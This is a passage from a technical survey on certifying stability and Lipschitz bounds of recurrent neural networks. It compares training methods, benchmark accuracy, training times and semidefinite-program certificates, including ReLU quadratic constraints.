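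The choice of projection can determine whether a reduced model is stable. For example, the matrix $A$ with rows $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$ is stable, with a diagonal storage matrix whose entries are $1$ and $6$. When $A$ is reduced to one state with $V = (1, 1)^\top$, the ordinary nearest-point projection gives $\hat A = 1.25$, which is unstable, while the projection weighted by the storage matrix gives the stable value $\hat A = 2.5/7 \approx 0.36$.

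The choice of $V$ determines how closely the small network matches the large one. Shakib's algorithm adjusts $V$ repeatedly to reduce the error in the linear part. The algorithm may not converge, but the guarantee holds at every iteration. In a test on a randomly generated network with 100 states, 100 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, a ten-state version produced errors less than a tenth the size of the output. The theorem bounds the small network's sensitivity but not the error between the two networks' outputs. The number of neurons also stays the same, so an implicit layer takes as much computation to solve as before.

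### Penalties, alternation and projection

Before the direct parameterisation, Revay and Manchester trained their contracting implicit networks with a penalty. They too factorised the constraint matrix, but they kept the model's unknowns and the factor $L$ as separate variables and added

$$\mu\,\|M - LL^\top\|^2$$

to the loss, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The weight $\mu$ started at 500 and rose tenfold whenever the violation exceeded 0.001. Nothing in this procedure forces $M$ to be positive semidefinite at any given step, and a small remaining violation can matter. The linear model $x_{t+1} = 1.0005x_t$ with $E = P = 1$ has

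$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1.0005\\ 1.0005 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A suitable $LL^\top$ matches every entry to within 0.00025, so the violation is within the tolerance. Yet the model is so unstable that a difference between two runs grows 148-fold in 10,000 steps. One could require $M - \epsilon I = LL^\top$ with $\epsilon$ above the tolerance, and a feasibility check of the finished weights would determine whether they satisfy the constraint.

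In their 2020 work on feedforward networks, Pauli and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which alternates between updating two copies of the weights. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy, $W$, to lower the training loss while staying close to the second. A semidefinite program then computes the second copy, $\bar W$, which must satisfy the Lipschitz constraint while staying close to the first. A third update increases the penalty on differences between the two. The guarantee holds throughout training, but only for $\bar W$, so if the copies still differ at the end, the network that fits the data best is not the certified one. Pauli and colleagues also fix the neurons' multipliers in advance, as in one version of their later barrier method. The convex form for recurrent models would not require this, since it is linear in the multipliers too.

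Projection corrects infeasible values instead of avoiding them. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, attach a layer to a neural network that moves its output $y$ to the nearest point satisfying a linear matrix inequality $F(y) \succeq 0$. No formula for this point exists in general, so they introduce an auxiliary matrix $Z$ and split the requirement into two easy ones:

1. $F(y) = Z$, a set of linear equations, for which the nearest solution has a formula.
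2. $Z \succeq 0$, for which the nearest matrix results from replacing all negative eigenvalues by zero.

The Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections repeatedly. Tang and colleagues prove that it converges to a feasible point if one exists. After any finite number of iterations, the output satisfies the first requirement exactly but the second only approximately, so they overstate the guarantee when they say the method enforces the inequality "by construction".

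In their experiments on control problems with two states, some outputs still violated the inequality after finitely many iterations. For one set of systems with larger disturbances than in training, 26% of outputs violated it after 500 iterations, 2.7% after 2,000 and none after 4,000. In a harder task that included designing a controller, 3.4% violated it after 4,000 iterations, compared with 79% for a network trained only with a penalty. In the first task, running 4,000 iterations was 9 to 35 times faster than using a standard solver. Training a recurrent model this way would require projecting its parameters at every gradient step, and each iteration of the projection would need the eigenvalues of the full constraint matrix. Projecting onto $F(y) \succeq \epsilon I$ and stopping once a Cholesky factorisation of $F(y)$ succeeds would guarantee that the inequality holds after finitely many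 iterations.

### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Is every iterate certified? | Main cost of the constraint per step | Effect on the loss surface | Adding a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-barrier | yes, with a feasibility check | one or more factorisations | steep near the edge | easy if it is an LMI in the same unknowns |
| Equilibrium network | yes, apart from rounding | one matrix product, plus the implicit layer | no walls, but redundant and flat near the edge | needs a new formula |
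| R2DN | yes, apart from rounding | a smaller matrix product and a Lipschitz-bounded network | similar to the equilibrium network | free choice of network; otherwise needs a new formula |
| Penalty | no | one matrix product | steeper as $\mu$ grows | easy, with another penalty |
| Alternation | only the second copy | a semidefinite program | pull towards the second copy | easy if it is an LMI |
| Projection | only in the limit | hundreds or thousands of eigenvalue computations | flat in directions that the projection undoes | easy if it is an LMI |

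Direct parameterisation has a clear advantage for the standard guarantees because it certifies every iterate with a moderate amount of computation. Some further requirements are easy to add. For example, to prescribe a contraction rate, one replaces $P$ with $P/\alpha$ in the formula for $E$, just as in the convex constraint.

Knowledge of a physical system's structure is harder to include. Suppose an engineer knows that the first of three tanks does not directly influence the third, and wants the corresponding entry of $A$ to be zero. With a barrier, keeping $E$ diagonal and fixing one entry of $F$ at zero is enough. This excludes some models, but the constraint stays linear in the remaining unknowns. In the direct parameterisation, that entry of $F$ is the inner product of two columns of $X$, which would have to stay perpendicular throughout training. This is a nonlinear equation, like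 those left to be solved in the Burer–Monteiro method, so the optimisation would no longer be unconstrained.

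## How do certified models compare in accuracy, sensitivity and training time?

Every method of enforcing a certificate restricts the weights, so a certified model may fit the data less closely than an unrestricted model of the same size. In a few experiments, the certified model is no less accurate. Most experiments measure accuracy by the normalised error $\|\tilde y - y\|/\|\tilde y\|$, where $\tilde y$ is the recorded output and $y$ is the model's output. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 100%.

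### Four masses on springs

In 2020, Revay and colleagues tested their first certified networks, which they trained with a log barrier, on a simulated chain of four masses connected by springs and dampers. The models had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. Each spring has a quarter of its full stiffness up to a displacement of one unit and its full stiffness beyond that. The chain responds differently to weak and strong forces, so a model that fits well at one force amplitude can fail at another.

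The training data consisted of 100 sequences of 1,000 steps each, at five steps per second. The force in these sequences changed at random intervals of up to 20 seconds, and its values had a standard deviation of 3 newtons. Revay and colleagues added measurement noise of "approximately 30dB". If this is a signal-to-noise ratio, the noise was about 3% of the signal, and no model could have predicted that 3%.

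The baselines were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and two older kinds of stable network (Miller and Hardt's, and contracting implicit networks). All models had ten states, but their numbers of parameters differed. With one input, a ten-unit LSTM's state update has 480 weights and biases, while the plain network's has 120.

At the training amplitude, the LSTM and the certified network with a finite but unspecified gain had similar errors, but the sensitivity found by gradient ascent was much larger for the LSTM. Revay and colleagues also tested every model at other amplitudes, with 300 random inputs. Errors rose quickly on both sides of the training amplitude for the plain network and the LSTM, and much more slowly for all the stable models. The certified network with an unspecified gain had the lowest errors throughout. In a typical run with a standard deviation of 10, it tracked the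 last mass, while the plain network and the LSTM were far off for long stretches.

Part of the LSTM's trouble with strong forces may come from its activation functions. Each entry of its output state lies between −1 and 1, so its prediction is bounded however strong the force. The other networks used ReLU and have no such limit. This limit cannot explain the whole result, because the plain network used ReLU and also failed.

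### Vibrations of a fighter jet

The equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues, which need no barrier, were tested on measured data from the F-16 ground vibration benchmark. A shaker on the fighter jet's wing vibrates the structure, and the models predict the acceleration at three points. The data come from seven experiments with varying amplitude, each with 73,728 samples. Four experiments were used for training and three for testing.

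Every model had about 118,000 trainable parameters. The plain network had 340 neurons, the LSTM had 170, and the equilibrium networks had 75 states and 150 neurons. Matching sizes this way puts the equilibrium networks at a disadvantage, because 90,000 of their parameters are entries of the matrix $X$, from which the direct parameterisation computes the weights. The finished acyclic network has only about 40,000 weights.

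| Guaranteed $\gamma$ | Acyclic: observed sensitivity | Acyclic: error | General: observed sensitivity | General: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.56 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| none prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.26 | 16.8% |

A moderate bound reduces accuracy only slightly. For the acyclic network, prescribing $\gamma = 40$ reduces the observed sensitivity by 60% and adds 3.9 percentage points to the error. Tightening the bound from 40 to 10 adds another 9.9 points. This larger increase is probably because the aircraft resonates. If a structure amplifies vibrations at some frequency by a factor of 40, a model with a gain of at most 10 can reproduce at most a quarter of the response there, however long it is trained.

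The general version has a higher test error than the acyclic version in every row, by up to 2.1 points. Since the general version includes every acyclic network, the gap must come from training or overfitting. A difference of a point or two between two kinds of model is therefore weak evidence that one kind is better.

When $\gamma$ was large or not prescribed, the equilibrium networks had slightly lower test errors than the LSTM. The contracting acyclic version had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for the barrier-based network of 2020. Revay and colleagues attribute this improvement to the extra matrix $D_{11}$, through which the neurons feed each other. However, they ran the older model with its own code, so differences in training may have contributed. Training an equilibrium network with $D_{11} = 0$ would separate the effect of the matrix from that of training.

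The second benchmark was a Wiener–Hammerstein system, in which a static nonlinearity sits between two linear filters. Strong process noise disturbs the training data but not the test data. The models had about 42,000 parameters, with 200 neurons in the plain network, 100 in the LSTM, and 40 states and 100 neurons in the equilibrium networks. Lower sensitivity again came with higher error. The equilibrium networks typically had about 1% of the plain network's observed sensitivity, compared with about 10% on the F-16 data. The training set contained two recordings of 8,192 samples, fewer samples than parameters. With so little data, many different models fit, and minimising simulation error does not favour insensitive ones.

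### What an observed sensitivity proves

Revay and colleagues perturbed the input of four F-16 models by a sequence of norm below 0.05 to show what these ratios mean. The amplification factors were 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. Judging by their order and size, the first two belong to the plain network and the LSTM, and the others to equilibrium networks with prescribed bounds of 40 and 10. At a factor of 980, the output changes by up to 49 in norm. A standardised signal from three sensors has a norm of about 55 over 1,024 steps, so a very small perturbation can change the prediction by nearly as much as the signal itself. At a factor of 8.6, the change is at most 0.43.

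All four factors are lower bounds. The true sensitivity of the acyclic network with $\gamma = 100$ is between 60.56 and 100. If the plain network's sensitivity is at least 980, the certified network is at most about a tenth as sensitive, even if the searches missed larger values. The network with no prescribed bound has no such upper bound on its sensitivity. Its value of 91 and the plain network's value of 980 are both lower bounds, so their ratio is evidence only to the extent that the search worked equally well on both networks.

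For guarantees of 10 to 40, the observed sensitivity is 86% to 92% of $\gamma$, so the proven bound is close to the true sensitivity and the search came close to finding the worst case. At $\gamma = 100$ the observed sensitivity is only about 60% of the bound. Training may have produced a network whose true sensitivity is well below 100, so the gap doesn't show that the proof is looser. The network trained with no prescribed bound had an observed sensitivity of 91, so a limit of 100 hardly constrains training. Solving a new semidefinite program for the trained weights might prove a much smaller bound.

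The value of $\gamma$ also depends on the units. Recording the same output in millimetres instead of metres makes it a thousand times larger. Revay and colleagues standardised the F-16 data, so their bound of 10 cannot be compared with a bound of 3 for the masses on springs.

### A ship in wind and waves

The least favourable results for certified networks come from outside the Sydney group that developed them. Frank and colleagues, most of them at the University of Stuttgart, trained barrier-constrained networks on data from a simulated patrol ship. The networks predict the ship's forward and sideways speeds, roll and yaw rates, and roll angle from six inputs describing the wind, propeller speed and rudders. The researchers had 96 hours of routine data, sampled once per second, and used 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. They also tested the models outside the training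 distribution, on another 29 hours of data with a wider range of propeller speeds and more frequent rudder changes. Training sequences lasted 50 seconds, but each test prediction ran for 900 seconds.

On the validation data, the best LSTM had a mean error of 0.032 over the five outputs, compared with 0.047 for the best plain network and 0.092 for the best constrained network. The gap was similar on the routine test data, where two constrained networks had errors of 0.091 and 0.093 and one unconstrained network had an error of 0.048. The constraint may not explain the whole gap, since every constrained run had stopped early near the edge of the feasible set.

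Outside the training distribution, the same kind of average made the models look equal: 0.199 and 0.200 for two constrained networks, 0.206 for an unconstrained one. But the average adds metres per second to radians, so the two speeds dominate it. The individual errors differ widely:

| Output | Two constrained networks | An unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (m/s) | 0.535 and 0.525 | 0.737 |
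| Sideways speed (m/s) | 0.403 and 0.416 | 0.261 |
| Yaw rate (rad/s) | 0.0139 and 0.0145 | 0.0057 |
| Roll angle (rad) | 0.036 and 0.037 | 0.018 |

The constrained networks predicted forward speed better than the unconstrained networks, but their errors on the other three quantities were about 1.5 to 2.5 times as large. Roll angle matters most for judging the risk of capsizing, and the constrained networks' error on it was about 2 degrees, compared with 1 degree for the unconstrained networks.

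Frank and colleagues also argue that constrained networks generalise better because their error grows by a smaller factor when the data change. But this factor can be smaller just because a model's error was higher to begin with. If one model's error rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and another's from 0.09 to 0.20, the second model's error grows by a smaller factor, but it predicts the unfamiliar data no better.

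The sensitivity results favour the constraint more clearly. Frank and colleagues set $\gamma^2$ between 5 and 40, so the guaranteed upper bounds on the gain lay between 2.2 and 6.3. Attacks on the unconstrained networks produced gains above these limits, while those on the constrained networks produced gains well below their limits. Frank and colleagues attribute this gap to conservative constraints, but their search was also narrower than that of Revay and colleagues. It fixed one of the two inputs at a recorded sequence and varied only the other, so it could have missed a worse pair far from any recording.

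### Time

How much the guarantee slows training varies even more than how much it reduces accuracy. The table gives times per epoch, which are comparable only within one experiment.

| Experiment | Hardware | Model | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses on springs, 2020 | desktop processor | plain network | 10.1 |
| | | LSTM | 18.7 |
| | | certified, with barrier | 37.6 |
| Ship, 2022 | A100 graphics processor | LSTM | 0.85 |
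| | | same form as certified, no constraint | 2.5 |
| | | certified, with barrier | 26.8 |
| F-16, 2025 | RTX 4090 graphics processor | acyclic equilibrium network | 85.0 |
| | | R2DN | 16.8 |

The barrier-trained network took twice as long per epoch as the LSTM in 2020, but about 32 times as long in the ship experiment. There, an unconstrained network of the same form, also with 64 neurons, took about three times as long per epoch as the LSTM. The model's form and implementation therefore account for a factor of about three, and the barrier, feasibility checks and backtracking account for the remaining factor of 11. The best constrained run took 3 hours and 11 minutes for 427 epochs, and the best LSTM run took 28 minutes for 2,000.

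On the F-16 data, the equilibrium network needed about as many training steps as the LSTM and reached a slightly lower training loss, but its implicit layer makes each step slow. In 2025, Barbara and colleagues compared it with R2DN, which has no such layer, on three tasks, with ten random initialisations each and similar numbers of parameters:

| Task | Equilibrium network: seconds per epoch | R2DN: seconds per epoch | Equilibrium network: test result | R2DN: test result |
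|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibrations (error) | 85.0 | 16.8 | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| State estimation (error) | 0.663 | 0.565 | 9.19% | 8.81% |
| Feedback control (cost) | 5.66 | 0.564 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

R2DN trained five times faster on the F-16 data and ten times faster in the control task, where training runs the model over long sequences. The speedup was only 15% in state estimation, because the models learned to predict one step at a time and called the implicit layer fewer times per epoch. Accuracy was about equal except on the F-16 data, where the loss of 1.2 points is small but probably real, since the standard deviations across initialisations were only 0.22 and 0.33.

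Revay and colleagues introduced a state-estimation task that shows a use of contraction beyond prediction. A network must reconstruct the state of a reaction-diffusion equation, of the kind used in models of combustion, at 51 points from a known boundary value and one measurement in the middle. Two simulations of the equation that start from different states need not converge, so simulating the equation alongside the real process does not reveal its state. The contracting network started from a wrong estimate and soon tracked the true state. Contraction ensures only that the effect of the initial estimate fades. Whether the network ends up near the true state depends on how accurately it learned to predict the next step.

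Barbara and colleagues also measured how computing time grows with a network's ability to fit complicated functions. They trained single-state networks on a wavy function whose slope with respect to the state stays below about 0.9, and measured this ability by the inverse of the test error. More accurate networks took longer to run in both families, but the time rose much faster for the equilibrium networks. A later version of the paper adds image classification, using models of about 130,000 parameters that receive each image as a sequence of pixels. It describes the two families' performance across all tasks as similar.

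All these R2DN experiments use contracting models without a prescribed $\gamma$. They therefore leave open how much accuracy R2DN loses under a tight bound.

### Who trained the baselines

Manchester's group in Sydney developed the barrier method and the two direct parameterisations. It also ran every comparison above except the one on the ship, and trained the competing models itself. This doesn't imply bias, but a team usually knows how to tune its own method better than other methods.

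The F-16 benchmark gives an idea of how much such details matter. Revay and colleagues report an error of 16.2% for the contracting acyclic network, while Barbara and colleagues, who say they used the same experimental set-up, report 20.5% for the same kind of network. This difference of 4.3 points between two implementations from one group is larger than the increase in error from prescribing $\gamma = 40$, and more than three times the difference between the equilibrium network and R2DN.

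As a safeguard, *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) compares its models with LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) that Champneys and colleagues trained independently in 2024. The comparison uses an older Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark, a circuit without the strong process noise. This benchmark is also small, with 100,000 samples for training and validation and baselines of 32 states. Experiments of this size can show that certification is practical for a model of one circuit or one vibrating structure. They provide little evidence about networks with millions of weights, where computation that grows with the cube of the constraint matrix's size would matter much more.

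### Certificate or regularisation?

Several of these studies suggest that certified models perform better on unfamiliar inputs. The constraint can help by excluding sensitive models during training, but the certificate itself does not change the weights and so cannot improve predictions. Other forms of regularisation, such as weight decay, early stopping or adding noise to the inputs, also discourage sensitive models and require less computation.

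In the experiment with masses on springs, all the stable models generalized better to new amplitudes, and the best of them was the certified network without a prescribed gain. On the F-16 data, which also included test recordings at other amplitudes, every tightening of the gain bound $\gamma$ increased the error. So stability seems to have helped, but guaranteeing a small $\gamma$ did not. Early stopping alone is not enough to explain the mass-spring result, since Revay and colleagues used a validation set to stop training.

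A stability constraint might prevent a problem that weight decay does not. If weight decay halved the recurrent weight of the neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(3x_t + u_t)$ to 1.5, the neuron would still have two stable rest states. Training would not reveal this if the data never brought the state near the boundary between them. A contraction constraint rules out two stable states for every input, including inputs with amplitudes absent from the data.

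Strictly enforcing the constraint may still be unnecessary for accuracy. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) derives a sufficient condition for the input-to-state stability of an LSTM and adds a penalty that encourages the network to meet it. On data from a thermal system, the resulting LSTM predicted better than ordinary LSTMs and GRUs, a GRU trained with a similar penalty, and a physics-based model. Input-to-state stability does not bound the incremental gain, so the method does not provide the guarantee discussed here. Training also used a special form of early stopping, so it is hard to say how much the penalty contributed to the improvement.

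Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, use linear matrix inequalities but do not certify the network. They fit a linear model to the state updates of a trained LSTM, use it to estimate how strongly a shift in the inputs can disturb the states, and then modify the LSTM to reduce this effect without retraining it. They report smaller errors on shifted data. Any bound they obtain applies to the linear model, so the LSTM may violate it.

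The constrained networks of Miller and Hardt may have done well because their tasks needed little memory, and the same may be true of their LSTMs. Miller and Hardt give conditions under which an LSTM is stable when several of its steps are treated as a single step. If the forget gate, which controls how much of the old state is kept, can reach 0.9, the absolute values in each row of that gate's recurrent weight matrix must add up to less than 0.01. The gate then barely depends on the previous state. They were somewhat surprised that models meeting such conditions still performed well on several tasks.

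None of the comparisons above includes an uncertified model trained to be less sensitive, which would be a fairer baseline. One could train plain ReLU networks on the mass-spring system with a penalty on the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and adjust the penalty until their observed sensitivity matches that of the certified networks. If the penalised networks then did as well as the certified ones at a standard deviation of 10, regularisation in general would explain the certified networks' advantage. If they still failed to track the last mass, that would be evidence that the advantage comes from the contraction constraint itself.

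## Can a network that is already trained be certified, and how tightly?

Certifying a network does not require retraining it. For fixed weights, the semidefinite program finds the smallest $\gamma$ that the basic proof can establish, whether or not the network was trained under a constraint.

For a network trained without a constraint, the program may have no solution. Either the network has no finite incremental gain, like the neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(3x_t + u_t)$, or the proof is too conservative. Using gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output difference to input difference helps to tell these cases apart. If the ratio keeps growing with the length of the sequence, a less conservative proof is unlikely to help.

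Several finer proofs have appeared since 2024. Some bound the difference between two runs, which is what robustness requires. Others bound only the size of the output, or show only that the state returns to zero. The proofs use similar matrices, and often the same symbol $\gamma$, so the results are easy to confuse.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Hamelbeck and Schiffer fix the number of time steps $N$. A recurrent network that runs for $N$ steps is a feedforward network with $N$ layers that share their weights, so the sound version of LipSDP, with diagonal multipliers, applies almost unchanged. Their method, RNN-SDP, bounds only the difference between the last outputs of two runs.

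For the network $x_t = \tanh(Wx_{t-1} + Uu_t + b)$ with output $y_t = Cx_t$, RNN-SDP minimises $\rho$ subject to

$$|C\Delta x_N|^2 - \rho\Big(|\Delta x_0|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^N|\Delta u_t|^2\Big) + \sum_{t=1}^N \Gamma_t \le 0$$

for all values of the differences. $\Gamma_t$ is the weighted sum of the neurons' constraints at step $t$, with separate multipliers for every step. It is nonnegative in real runs, so $\sqrt\rho$ bounds the change in the last output relative to the combined change in the initial state and the inputs. The inequality needs no storage function, and it has a solution for every finite $N$, even if the network is unstable. In that case the bound may grow without limit as $N$ increases.

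The initial state counts as one more input, which explains why the sensitivity of the tank networks fell with sequence length before levelling off. Take the single neuron

$$x_t = \tanh(0.9x_{t-1} + 0.2u_t), \qquad y_t = x_t.$$

Its worst case lies near zero, where tanh is steepest, and the squared sensitivity of the last output is

$$0.81^N + 0.04\,(1 + 0.81 + \dots + 0.81^{N-1}).$$

The sensitivity falls from 0.92 for one step to 0.55 for ten and 0.46 for fifty. The first term is the fading influence of the initial state, and the second is the accumulated influence of the inputs. The sensitivity would rise with $N$ instead if the input weight were above 0.44.

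### Cost and tightness

With $m$ inputs, $n$ neurons and $N$ steps, the constraint matrix has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows. For three inputs, ten neurons and 100 steps, it has 1,310 rows, compared with 23 for the one-step inequality. Factorising the larger matrix takes nearly 200,000 times as much work unless the solver exploits its many zeros. Bounding every output of a sequence also takes $N$ separate programs, one for each length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer evaluated 100 networks at lengths from 1 to 100 but report neither solution times nor the number of neurons.

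They did not compare RNN-SDP with a cheaper upper bound. One was available, because they had trained their networks to have $\|W\| < 1$. Multiplying the bounds of the single steps limits the sensitivity of the last output to

$$\|C\|\sqrt{q^{2N} + \|U\|^2\,\frac{1-q^{2N}}{1-q^2}}, \qquad q = \|W\|.$$

A semidefinite program can give a tighter bound than this formula. For example, if $W$ has rows $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0, 0)$ and $U = C = I$, the formula gives 2.29 for long sequences, while RNN-SDP gives $\sqrt{1.81} \approx 1.35$, which is exact. The size of the improvement for the tank networks is unknown.

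Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap of about 30% between RNN-SDP and the gradient-ascent search on long sequences to approximations that compound from layer to layer. A more specific reason is probably that the proof allows every neuron any slope from 0 to 1 at every step, even when the network cannot produce those slopes together. In a single step it usually can, because the free initial state can move every neuron to the steepest part of tanh. But later states depend on earlier ones, and three inputs cannot control many neurons independently.

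Hamelbeck and Schiffer's argument for choosing the last output is mistaken. They say that a ratio over the whole sequence can understate sensitivity. In their example, the inputs change by 4 and 3 and the outputs by 5 and 0. The ratio over the sequence is 1, although the first output changed by 1.25 times the change in the first input. But a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all input changes. If only the first input changes, again by 4, the first output still changes by 5, so the ratio over the sequence is at least 1.25. The constant for the whole sequence is therefore never smaller than the one for a single output.

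The incremental gain can be much larger than the sensitivity of a single output to the inputs. For $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ with $y_t = x_t$, the gain is 10, while the sensitivity of a single output is at most 2.29. The numbers from RNN-SDP are therefore not comparable with the $\gamma$ of earlier methods. A bound $L$ on each output implies only the bound $L\sqrt N$ on a sequence of $N$ steps, which is ten times as large for 100 steps.

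### Where the one-step proof loses accuracy

For a guarantee over unlimited time, we need the one-step inequality again. It can be loose because it measures the stored disturbance with one quadratic function, uses one diagonal multiplier matrix for all time steps, and covers every possible input.

Relaxing the storage function by letting its matrix change from step to step in a repeating cycle does not by itself improve $\gamma$. The inequality is linear in the storage matrices and the multipliers, so averaging it over one cycle gives a constant storage matrix and constant multipliers that satisfy it with the same $\gamma$. A relaxed storage function can improve $\gamma$ only if it is non-quadratic, like the one Tobenkin and colleagues built from a nonlinear $e(x)$, or if it depends on earlier signals as well as the current state.

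The multipliers offer more room to tighten the certificate, since they could link neurons to each other or to their own past values. For slope-restricted functions in general, links across time are valid for a single run but not for the difference between two runs. ReLU allows further links, but most have the same limitation.

### Constraints that exploit ReLU

The output $w = \phi(v)$ of a ReLU neuron is never negative, never below its input, and always equal to either zero or the input. For any two neurons $i$ and $j$, this gives

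$$w_iw_j \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - v_i)\,w_j \ge 0, \qquad w_i(v_i - w_i) = 0.$$

The equation is especially useful because its multiplier can have either sign. The indices $i$ and $j$ can also refer to the same neuron at two different times.

All three statements concern values within one run, not differences between two runs. Suppose one neuron's input moves from 1 to 2 and another's from 2 to 1. The product of their outputs is 2 in both runs, but the product of the differences is −1. The equation also fails for differences, since an input that moves from −1 to 2 gives $\Delta w(\Delta v - \Delta w) = 2$ instead of 0.

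Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, describe all the quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies. Each neuron is either on or off, so $n$ neurons have $2^n$ patterns, and within one pattern the outputs depend linearly on the sizes of the inputs. A quadratic inequality therefore holds for the layer exactly when one matrix per pattern is copositive, meaning that $z^\top Mz \ge 0$ for every $z$ without negative entries. For example,

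$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

is copositive because $2z_1z_2 \ge 0$ for such $z$, but it is not positive semidefinite.

Only ReLU and its mirror image $-\phi(-v)$ satisfy the complete set of quadratic constraints. No quadratic constraint can distinguish the two, because a quadratic expression has the same value when all its variables change sign, so the set describes ReLU as closely as such constraints can. The resulting bound may still be loose because the proof still uses a quadratic storage function.

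The complete set of constraints is practical only for small networks. With 150 neurons there are more than $10^{45}$ patterns, and testing even one large matrix for copositivity is intractable in general. Researchers usually check instead whether the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one without negative entries, which is equivalent to copositivity for matrices with up to four rows. In an example with four neurons, Vahedi Noori and colleagues increased the strength of the feedback through the neurons. They proved a finite gain, which bounds the size of the output, up to a strength of about 0.70 with earlier ReLU constraints and about 1.10 with the complete set.

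*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) links different times by treating $N$ steps as one large step with $N$ times as many neurons. For a model with four states and two neurons, the bound on the ordinary gain fell from 7.56 at $N = 1$ to 3.13 at $N = 6$. With constraints that use only the slope limits, it fell from 34.4 to 4.26. No program took longer than 1.3 seconds. These bounds also limit only the size of the output.

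Dynamic constraints use overlapping windows instead of separate blocks. A filter stores a neuron's last $N$ inputs and outputs, and the storage function depends on these as well as on the state. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a single ReLU neuron and proves only that the state returns to zero. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2026), working on the ordinary gain, extend it to many neurons and show that the new constraints include all the corresponding dynamic constraints for slope-restricted functions.

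### One feedback loop and two different margins

The papers from 2024 and 2025 share a test case that shows how far apart the two kinds of guarantee can be. A single ReLU neuron acts in a feedback loop:

$$y_{t+2} = 0.5y_{t+1} + 2w_{t+1} + 0.92w_t, \qquad w_t = \phi(d_t - \alpha y_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the input and $\alpha \ge 0$ is the strength of the feedback. The test measures the largest $\alpha$ at which each method can prove that the state returns to zero when there is no input.

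| Constraint on the neuron | $N$ | Largest proved $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limits, one step | 1 | 0.65 |
| Slope limits, blocks of steps | 12 | 0.89 |
| Slope limits, dynamic | 4 | 0.91 |
| ReLU, blocks of steps | 4 | 2.2 |
| ReLU, blocks of steps | 12 | 182 |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4 | 221 |

The state returns to zero for every $\alpha$, so even a margin of 221 is an underestimate. Without input, the neuron is on only while $y$ is negative, and its output pushes $y$ upwards. If $y$ stays negative, its magnitude at least halves at every step. Once $y$ is nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, the neuron remains off, and $y$ soon begins to halve at every step.

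For two runs under the same input, the margin is about 0.651. Choose an input that switches the neuron on at even steps and off at odd steps in both runs. Every two steps then multiply a small difference in $y$ by

$$0.5(0.5 - 2\alpha) - 0.92\alpha = 0.25 - 1.92\alpha.$$

This factor exceeds 1 in absolute value when $\alpha > 1.25/1.92 \approx 0.651$. The simplest proof in the table, which is valid for differences, already reaches this limit, so no finer constraint could improve on it.

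At $\alpha = 1$, the ReLU constraints over blocks of five steps prove that the loop has a finite ordinary gain. Suppose the input alternates between 3.56 and 2.28. In one run, the neuron's output alternates between 1 and 0. If a second run with the same input starts with $y$ larger by 0.001, the difference in $y$ grows about 170-fold in 20 steps, and the second run's output eventually settles into the cycle 2.35, 0, 0, 0. The difference never dies out, however small it was at the start, so the loop has no finite incremental gain.

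### Coupling neurons in a proof about two runs

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe the complete set of incremental constraints for ReLU, which compare two runs of the network. Each neuron can be on or off in each run, so $n$ neurons have $4^n$ possible patterns. For a feedforward network with three neurons, the complete set reduced the Lipschitz bound from 1.2528 with diagonal multipliers to 1.1817. This bound limits how much two outputs can differ relative to the difference between their inputs. Ten million random input pairs gave a lower bound that matches 1.1817 to all reported digits. Computing time rose from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds.

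One can check this result by hand. The network is linear when each neuron is fixed as on or off, and the largest amplification over the eight possible patterns is 1.1817, which occurs when all three neurons are on.

The better bound comes from considering the neurons jointly, not from the special shape of ReLU. For any input difference $\Delta v > 0$ and any slope $s$ between 0 and 1, ReLU has slope exactly $s$ between the inputs $s\Delta v$ and $-(1-s)\Delta v$. Swapping the two inputs covers negative $\Delta v$. Pairs of ReLU inputs can therefore produce every combination of differences that the slope restriction permits. Any incremental quadratic constraint that holds for ReLU must also hold for tanh, which satisfies the same restriction, so the bound of 1.1817 applies to a tanh network with the same weights.

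Even joint constraints cannot lower the provable bound of 1 for the earlier network $y = \phi(u) - \phi(u)$.

In principle, the complete incremental set could also cover the neurons of a recurrent model over several steps. For two neurons and six steps, that would require almost 17 million copositivity conditions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues propose a much smaller family based on the inequality

$$(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j \ge 0.$$

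This inequality holds for all neurons with slopes between 0 and 1, unlike the invalid coupling in LipSDP. Adding the inequality did not improve the bound in the three-neuron example.

### Certificates for a limited region

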